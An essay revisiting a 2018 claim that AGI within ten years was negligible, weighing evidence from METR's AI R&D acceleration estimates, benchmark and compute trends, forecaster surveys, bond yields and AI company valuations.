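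Still, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is less specialized than Deep Blue, whose methods were useful for little besides chess. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, infers from the labels on an OpenAI chart that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or shares its pretraining. If so, the proof came from the same base model as a product that people use for ordinary office work.

### Does AI speed up AI research yet?

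For several years Baumann looked right that AI would not vastly speed up AI research before it was highly intelligent. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI (METR, 2026). By early 2026 METR thought AI was probably making developers faster, but it could no longer measure the effect well because it had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and because some developers now ran several agents at once.

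Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if each line was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data.

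Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

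Outsiders have to take a lot of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks about a role and declined it. This evidence is much better than Karnofsky's private conversations in 2016, but the best of it is still not public.

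Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides progress into more computing and better methods. If computing grows as before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. The figure is 3 if the two used to contribute equally and 2.5 if methods contributed two-thirds. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two- to threefold takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's rough final estimate is about tenfold, because ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

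Staff impressions deserve some suspicion, since developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But if Cotra is roughly right, researchers work as if they had ten times as much time, using AI that METR says cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. That is close to what Baumann found implausible. And if talented researchers are the main bottleneck, as he suspected, a tool that makes a company's existing researchers more productive is even more useful.

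The best alternative explanation, from a November 2026 comment by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. The leading score on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The slope of Anthropic's scores didn't roughly double until late 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the index, also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits this account rather well.

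Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies in effect that public models can mislead. Their scores alone are consistent with one jump followed by a return to the old pace, but the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. The internal scores are still consistent with nostalgebraist's version, in which the slope changed once and then stayed constant. A single change of slope would still have brought AGI closer, but it would not be a reason to expect the pace to double again.

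So METR's central estimate of the pace is more likely right than not, but the cause is less certain. METR was also willing to criticise Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

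The pretraining losses of OpenAI's models are a second sign of acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

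Loss can fall seven times faster without an equal speed-up in progress towards AGI. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve in response, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the source of much of its skill at code and science. Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

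gw offers a duller explanation for the break itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 it released a model that Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. The old rate was then unusually slow and the new one partly catch-up. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, and that seems fair. A company can catch up only once, so this explanation predicts that the loss will soon fall more slowly. If it is still falling at 0.156 a year at the end of 2027, catch-up will be a poor explanation.

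### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Since 2018, spending on the largest training runs has grown by orders of magnitude. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the budget of the AlphaGo Zero experiment would pay for less than two days on the processors that trained GPT-6 Astra. But no company can keep multiplying its spending at this rate for another decade.

The slowdown in computing growth may have started. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold a year still amounts to almost 100-fold in five years. But AI progress has not slowed since 2023, as it should have if it depended only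 on computing power.

Reinforcement learning is also limited by the compute it needs. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates that another gain the size of a GPT generation, from reinforcement learning alone, would take a million times the training compute of a model like Grok 4, which already used one of the world's largest data centres. Each generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and earlier research suggested that a model could get the same gain by using about 1,000 times as much compute when it answers. On OpenAI's charts for o1, reinforcement learning needed twice as many factors of ten as answering did for the same gain, which raises 1,000 to 1,000,000.

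Ord also explains why the early gains took so little extra computing. When reinforcement learning used 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raised the total used in training by 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

The calculation is sound for a fixed method, but a year later horizons were still doubling every few months. The methods evidently did not stay fixed, and pretraining began to improve again. If gw is right about catch-up, the help from pretraining may fade too. Progress would then depend heavily on new methods, which makes METR's finding about research speed even more important.

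Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress around 2024 on four measures and found it on three. Progress continued at the same pace on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual problem, without outside tools. This may be because developers have not concentrated their training on such problems.

Economic data give the least support to short timelines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI could already replace most office workers cheaply, one would expect faster growth before long. Because factories took decades to get much out of electricity, the figure is only weak evidence about what AI can do, but it is strong evidence that the world is nowhere near meeting Baumann's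 economic definition, which requires machines to produce half of the world's output.

The combined revenue of leading AI companies, by contrast, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's growth had since slowed to 47% a quarter, which is still almost fivefold a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, annualised, is less than a thousandth of world output. A few more years of such growth would make AI a large part of the economy, but hardly any business of this size has sustained it for that long.

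### Extrapolating to 2028 and 2036

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and assumes a constant doubling time. A working year is 2,000 hours, and a career is 40 working years.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2028 | Horizon reaches a whole career |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 4 working years | late 2029 |
| 7 months | about 4 working months | early 2033 |
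| 12 months | about 5 working weeks | 2037 |

A career-length horizon would arrive after December 2036 only if the doubling time rose to more than 11 months, three times its recent value. That could happen if computing power becomes scarce and research does not speed up to compensate. METR has nothing close to a career-length task, and it isn't clear what a coherent forty-year software task would be.

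None of this gives a date for AGI under Baumann's definition, because that date depends on the last ability to arrive, and METR's trend tracks some of the first. To meet the original window, AI would have to go from designing no useful evaluations to doing any intellectual task by late 2028, and two years is very little time for that. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up rose from 0.5% to 63% in six months, so a low score today does not rule out AGI by then. The trends cannot establish that AGI will arrive in the original window, but they are strong enough that the probability can no longer be called negligible.

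Nobody has measured the weak abilities for long enough to fit a trend, so extrapolation can't show whether they will catch up in the ten years to 2036. The record since 2018 does count against the lowest estimates, though. Someone who starts from Davidson's prior of about 2.6% for these ten years can end up at 2% only by thinking that this record is less likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, which is hard to justify.

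## Which forecasters and markets to believe

Benchmark trends don't give a date for AGI, so most people who want one rely on someone else's judgement. Baumann considered doing this in 2018 and saw a problem with each group he might have trusted. In some surveys, machine learning researchers gave a non-negligible chance of human-level AI within ten years. Yet most of the researchers he met dismissed the idea without seriously engaging with it, though one reader of his post had not noticed this. Effective altruists who had studied the question gave short timelines more weight, but people who expect AGI soon are much more likely to spend years thinking about it, and there was little outside evidence that these people were experts. Investors have a strong incentive to be right, and Baumann thought they were confidently dismissing the possibility of AGI arriving soon.

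He thought fewer people believed in short timelines than you would expect if AGI were close, when only a few stubborn professors should still doubt it. Some people would believe in short timelines even if AGI were far away, because every AI boom convinces somebody, and he was less sure whether the actual number of believers was higher than that.

Opinion among researchers has changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher can want that because of fraud or unemployment, without expecting AGI within ten years, but the result suggests that the field does not find the subject silly. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Baumann's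 second question is therefore much less helpful to a sceptic than it was. His first question matters more, because a boom this large would convince many people that AGI was near even if it were decades away.

### The forecasts side by side

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at major AI conferences or in major AI journals.

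The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, debated them in teams, and then revised them. For AGI, they predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed.

LEAP put its own AGI question to panellists in April and May 2026. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses the answers to set up a model of AI progress, gives the number of experts as 205. Their median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Allowing for the 80% chance of that, the probability is 40% by 2050 and would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

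*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a small summit for leaders in existential risk and agreed to share their answers. The organisers collected the answers in February 2026. The survey defines AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

Several well-known people also gave forecasts in the autumn of 2026. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg called the 65% estimate provisional. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait and gave his forecasts in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

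| Who | When | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | The same | 3% by 2030 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Up to 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of 2025 roles | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
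| 205 LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 40% by 2047 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Expected by late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
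| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any expert | 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

In 2022 the XPT superforecasters, some of the world's best forecasters, agreed with Baumann, giving 1% to a period that covers the whole 2018 window and a little more. A year later, AI researchers gave 10% to HLMI by 2027, a harder outcome with an earlier deadline. Erdil's deadline, "before 2029", falls almost exactly at the end of the 2018 window. He is one of the 2026 forecasters who expect slower progress, yet he gives this demanding outcome a probability ten times Baumann's upper figure.

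The LEAP experts' forecast is the lowest in the table made in 2026, at roughly 15% for the present window if the hazard rate is constant. None of these forecasts is close to 1–2%.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, have changed their estimates more than the surveyed researchers have. According to Sarma and colleagues, the users' estimates for AGI went from about fifty years away to about five, counted from 2025, even for versions of the question that require robotics.

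### How the wording moves the answer

One of Baumann's readers remarked that small changes in wording could shift researchers' forecasts by 75 years. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from 2023 to see how this happens, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

AI Impacts asked respondents about either tasks (HLMI) or occupations ("full automation of labor"). It gave half of the respondents a number of years and asked for a probability, and gave the other half a probability and asked for a number of years. The table shows what the median answers imply for the following ten years. Where respondents gave years, the last column is a new calculation that assumes a constant hazard up to the first date and between dates.

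| Target | What AI Impacts asked for | Median answer | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | A probability | 10% in 10 years | 10% |
| HLMI | A number of years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 | about 26% |
| All occupations | A probability | 0% in 10 years | 0% |
| All occupations | A number of years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 | about 3% |

So a single survey gives a typical probability for the next ten years of between 0% and 26%. Baumann could quote the third row in good faith, and his opponents could quote the first. The public has mostly heard the earlier dates because, as Adamczewski found, the HLMI results received far more coverage than the results for occupations.

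He recommends combining the two targets, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This stops people from picking the answer they like, but it doesn't make the researchers' beliefs consistent. The researchers also disagree with one another. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

The method of averaging matters too, especially when the dispute is about small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%, although that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. An average of odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. AI Impacts used the ordinary average, and Adamczewski found that on these data it behaves much like an average of odds in which every answer below 10% counts as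 10% and every answer above 90% counts as 90%. That makes it a poor way to choose between 10% and 2%, because it almost rules out 2%. But an average of odds gives enormous weight to anyone who enters a zero without much thought, and many of the respondents' curves were at or near zero for the early years.

People are bad at expressing small probabilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Those answers differ by a factor of 750,000, whereas Baumann and his opponents differ by a factor of only five to ten.

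*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, argues that surveys built around predictions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The 2023 answers support this argument. The median from such a survey is too unreliable to distinguish a 2% probability of AGI within ten years from a 10% probability.

Changes between rounds are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Whatever the researchers meant by their answers, they expected both sooner, possibly because ChatGPT came out between the two rounds.

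### A mistake in how LEAP reported its results

Careful forecasters can also get a question wrong. In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", and the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

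Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist could be nearly sure progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of their colleagues to say it was. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording of its report in December 2025.

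The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected slower progress had no separate option to choose. One of the institute's researchers replied that the phrase "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

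The first criticism was clearly right. The second looks weaker after another year. In the slow scenario, human-run labs still produce almost all scientific breakthroughs in 2030, but by October 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, as Todd notes, hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. The complaint about robots is fairer, but Baumann's definition of AGI doesn't require them.

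LEAP's question about AGI asks for a probability, so the mistake does not affect the 20% figure. That figure still depends on what a majority of the panel will say one day, and people who have spent years insisting that AI isn't AGI may be slow to change their minds.

### Who gets asked

Some of Baumann's readers discussed whether anyone could avoid the selection bias among effective altruists. One suggested looking only at those who had thought a lot about AI but had joined the movement for another cause. This reader had the impression that their timelines were about the same. Another replied that this removes only part of the bias, because a person who spends twenty hours on the question, decides that AGI isn't coming soon and goes back to working on malaria will probably never write about it. The same reader added that people were also happy to discuss AGI in twenty, thirty or fifty years,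 so doubting a ten-year timeline was no reason to leave the discussion.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found that 73% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2035, and their median was 2033. These respondents are an extreme case of selection, because hardly anyone becomes a leader in AI safety without being worried about AI. A commenter on the survey noted that such people probably have shorter timelines as well. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, though they are good evidence of what people in that field believe.

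Company leaders have a different bias. Hassabis and Legg have the advantage of knowing about unreleased models, but they also run or helped to found a company whose purpose is to build AGI. Legg is somewhat less open to the suspicion of hype, because he wrote at the end of 2011, long before the AI boom, that his forecast for human-level AGI centred on 2028.

Superforecasters are useful here because they earned the name by predicting elections and wars, not by being interested in AI. In LEAP, panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scwhere credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, 2047, is now three years earlier than the experts'.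 A move towards short timelines by people who started out sceptical is better evidence than the views of people who took up the subject because they already believed in short timelines.

Even so, agreement among forecasters counts for less when they rely on the same report. Lifland and colleagues present several simple extrapolations alongside their main model, and most of these put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They all agree with that date, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. But the largest influence on them was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. If that estimate is too high, or if the acceleration fades, most of the extrapolations will be wrong together. The group's record also calls for some caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the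 group now thinks has happened. The group acknowledges this and is still unsure what was wrong with its model.

### Track records

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to calibrate against, so people can only judge forecasters by their predictions about smaller things.

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened over the previous eighteen months, and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

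Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what length of task AI would be able to do with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and all three groups gave medians of three to four hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

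Forecasters' worst miss was in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI would take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, in a round published in 2026, the median was slightly later, at about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. This looks better, but at a constant hazard it is only about 6% a year. Todd had given a different version of the question 7% by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic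 Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The XPT superforecasters had already done badly on this kind of question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored some of the tournament's early results, including those for four AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the benchmark outcomes that occurred, while the experts had given 24.6%. For AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030 therefore deserves much less weight than their reputation suggests.

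Forecasts have not always underestimated progress, however. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 made around the start of that year, and found them broadly accurate on benchmarks but much too low on revenue. Overall, events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, though it also underestimated revenue. The scenario put the leading AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

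The oldest predictions erred in the opposite direction, by expecting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to Baumann's definition with physical work added. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. All three knew as much about AI as anybody alive, so people with Hassabis's or Legg's expertise can still be wrong by decades.

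Past failed predictions of AGI shouldn't each count as further evidence against the next one, because they would all have failed even if AGI were going to arrive next year. The record of Simon and Minsky is better evidence about how much to trust confident predictions made without measurements. They had a few programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, but no trend that anyone could have checked in 1970. Forecasters today have such trends, and have mostly been too cautious in extending them.

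### Does underestimating benchmarks mean underestimating AGI?

Todd forecast that a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath would take about five years, and it took about one. Suppose a LEAP expert made the same mistake and also expects AGI in 2050. There are at least three ways to correct the 2050 date.

If the expert was wrong only about how hard FrontierMath was, the date for AGI stays at 2050. If mathematics is a necessary step towards AGI and the later steps take as long as expected, AGI arrives four years earlier, in 2046. If AI progress in general is five times as fast as the expert expected, the remaining 24 years shrink to about five, and AGI arrives in 2031.

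Which of these is right depends on why the forecast failed. Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster one continued. He also misread how scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Correcting the first mistake should move the expected date of AGI closer, because it concerns the pace of progress, but learning to read benchmark scores correctly need not change anyone's view of AGI.

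Forecasters underestimated AI revenue as well as benchmark scores, so some of their error was about how useful AI would be. A benchmark may measure less than its makers hoped, but customers pay $100 billion a year for AI because it is useful to them. But AI can be useful without being able to do everything. Companies could sell a great deal of software that helps people write code without having any that could run a research project.

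There is also some evidence that skill at short-term prediction doesn't settle long-term questions. In the XPT, participants who did better on the early questions did not have clearly different views about long-term risks from those who did worse.

The disagreement about AI speeding up AI research is more directly relevant to AGI than any benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Such progress would be a threefold speed-up, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twofold, so neither group has been proved wrong. If the pace reaches threefold in 2027 or 2028, that will be a much better reason to discount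 the superforecasters' dates for AGI than their record on mathematics is.

For now, it is sensible to move the LEAP experts' forecasts earlier, though nobody can calculate by how much. Their rough 15% for the present window is therefore better read as a low estimate than a middle one. Company leaders' forecasts need to be moved later. If Hassabis's two to three years stretch by a factor of one to three, as the shorter predictions that Todd checked did, AGI arrives between late 2028 and late 2035. That range is entirely inside the present window and mostly after the 2018 one.

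### What interest rates show

Baumann's last group was investors, and his readers disagreed about how much investors' views were worth. David Manheim thought market predictions were mostly garbage beyond about three years, but that the high prices of technology shares suggested investors expected something important. Another reader answered that the prices weren't so high. Google then traded at 19 times its expected earnings, compared with 15 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and accounting rules exaggerated even that gap because they treat research spending as a cost instead of an investment.

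Interest rates avoid the problem of guessing which company will win. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish explained why in *AGI and the EMH*, an essay published in January 2023. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what people know.) If people expect AGI to make them far richer, they have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will mean little to them later. If they expect AGI to kill them, they have no reason to save for a time when they will be dead. In both cases people save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The standard model makes the real rate

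*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *γ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% a year to 10% raises the real rate by eight percentage points. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were nowhere near that high, so the three economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, friendly or deadly, within thirty years.

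An extreme case gives an upper limit on how well bond yields can distinguish a 2% chance of AGI from a 10% chance. Suppose AGI would make savings worthless to their owners, because everybody would be either dead or too rich to need them. A bond that pays out in ten years is then worth having only if AGI has not arrived by that time. To make up for a 2% chance of AGI, the bond has to pay an extra 0.2 percentage points a year. A 10% chance requires an extra 1.1 points, and a 50% chance an extra 7.2.

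The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about 1% in late 2018. It fell below −1% in 2021 and rose above 2% in 2023, mostly because of the pandemic, inflation and the central bank's response to both. These swings are too large for anyone to detect the 0.9-point difference between Baumann's upper figure and the one he was attacking. He was probably right that investors weren't thinking about AGI, but their indifference was not evidence that 2% was a better estimate than 10%.

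Interest rates are stronger evidence against very high probabilities. At the end of 2025 the same yield was still a little under 2%, and it's hard to see how that could include an extra seven percentage points for AGI. Either bond investors did not believe there was a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, or they did not expect it to change their lives very much.

The second possibility is serious, because an AGI that met Baumann's definition could still be too expensive to add much to growth for years. People might also react to the prospect of AGI by saving more, if they expect to lose their jobs and think owners of capital will do well, and that would push interest rates down. And a trader who is sure that AGI is coming can profit by betting on higher rates only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. If they agree only a month before AGI arrives, the trader will have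 paid to hold a losing position for years and will have just a month to use the profits.

A later study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that, contrary to the simple theory, long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought that extreme outcomes (extinction or an end to scarcity) had become less likely. It seems strange that an impressive new AI model would make people expect less from AI, but investors could have expected an even better one. Because there were only a few releases, other news could also have moved the market.

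### What AI company valuations show

Share prices have suggested more optimism about AI than bonds have. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reports that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. That was about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and the company was making a loss.

Investors with very different beliefs about AGI could value Anthropic at almost the same price. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year, so money they will receive in ten years is worth about 39% as much today. If they think Anthropic will make $180 billion a year in profit by 2036, and that its shares will then sell for 25 times profit, the company is worth about $1.74 trillion now. That profit would be slightly more than the record $161 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco made in 2022, so the forecast is very optimistic,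 but it doesn't require AGI. Now suppose that Anthropic will be worth $40 trillion in 2036 if AGI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. An 11% chance of AGI gives almost the same price.

A high valuation therefore shows that investors expect AI to earn a lot of money, which makes it hard to claim, as Baumann could in 2018, that they are ignoring AI. It doesn't show whether they expect AGI. A low valuation would not have ruled out AGI either, because competition could pass most of the gains to customers, governments could tax or seize them, or a company could cause a catastrophe that left it unable to pay dividends.

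Share prices also move too much for anyone to infer a probability from them. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of listing but stood about 45% above it by 4 December. If the whole price had come from the chance of AGI in the second example, that chance would have risen by almost half in about two weeks.

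## Whether a small probability should change what people do

Baumann's post argues that the probability of AGI within ten years is negligible, and estimates it at 1–2%. One reader guessed that the people he was arguing against would call even 1–2% non-negligible. On this view, AGI would matter so much that a 1% chance is reason enough to work on it. Baumann could therefore be right about the number without giving them a reason to change their plans.

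Whether a probability is negligible depends on the decision. Most people would ignore a 1% chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Another reader asked whether anyone would try less hard to deflect an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting Earth than one with a 10% chance. If not, the reader thought, the difference between the two estimates of AGI hardly mattered.

Astronomers do treat the two probabilities differently. The network that links observatories (IAWN) and the group that links space agencies (SMPAG) agreed on these rules, according to IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

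- above 1%, for an object larger than 10 metres, IAWN issues a warning
- above 1% within 50 years, for an object larger than 50 metres, space agencies start planning possible missions
- above 10% within 20 years, for an object larger than 20 metres, countries should start preparing on the ground

The 1% threshold for official notice is a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late. In January 2025, IAWN gave official notice that the asteroid 2024 YR4, probably 40 to 90 metres across, had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The space agencies decided it was too early for immediate action, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. IAWN (2025) planned another formal notice if the chance rose above 10%. The chance peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by late February, as IAWN reported in its final notification.

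So a 1% probability was enough to justify cheap steps, and 10% would have justified more expensive ones. But waiting made sense partly because a few more weeks of observation could settle most of the question. No similar observation is available for AGI. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that uncertainty about AI timelines will probably last until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses will be left.

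### A worked example

The expected benefit of a programme to make AGI safer is

*B* = *p* × *h* × *a* × *V*

where *p* is the chance of AGI in the period, *h* is the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, *a* is the share of that harm the programme averts, and *V* is the value of avoiding the catastrophe. The programme is worth its cost *C* if *p* is greater than *C*/(*h* × *a* × *V*). Below that break-even point, the probability of AGI is negligible for this decision, though it may not be for a cheaper one.

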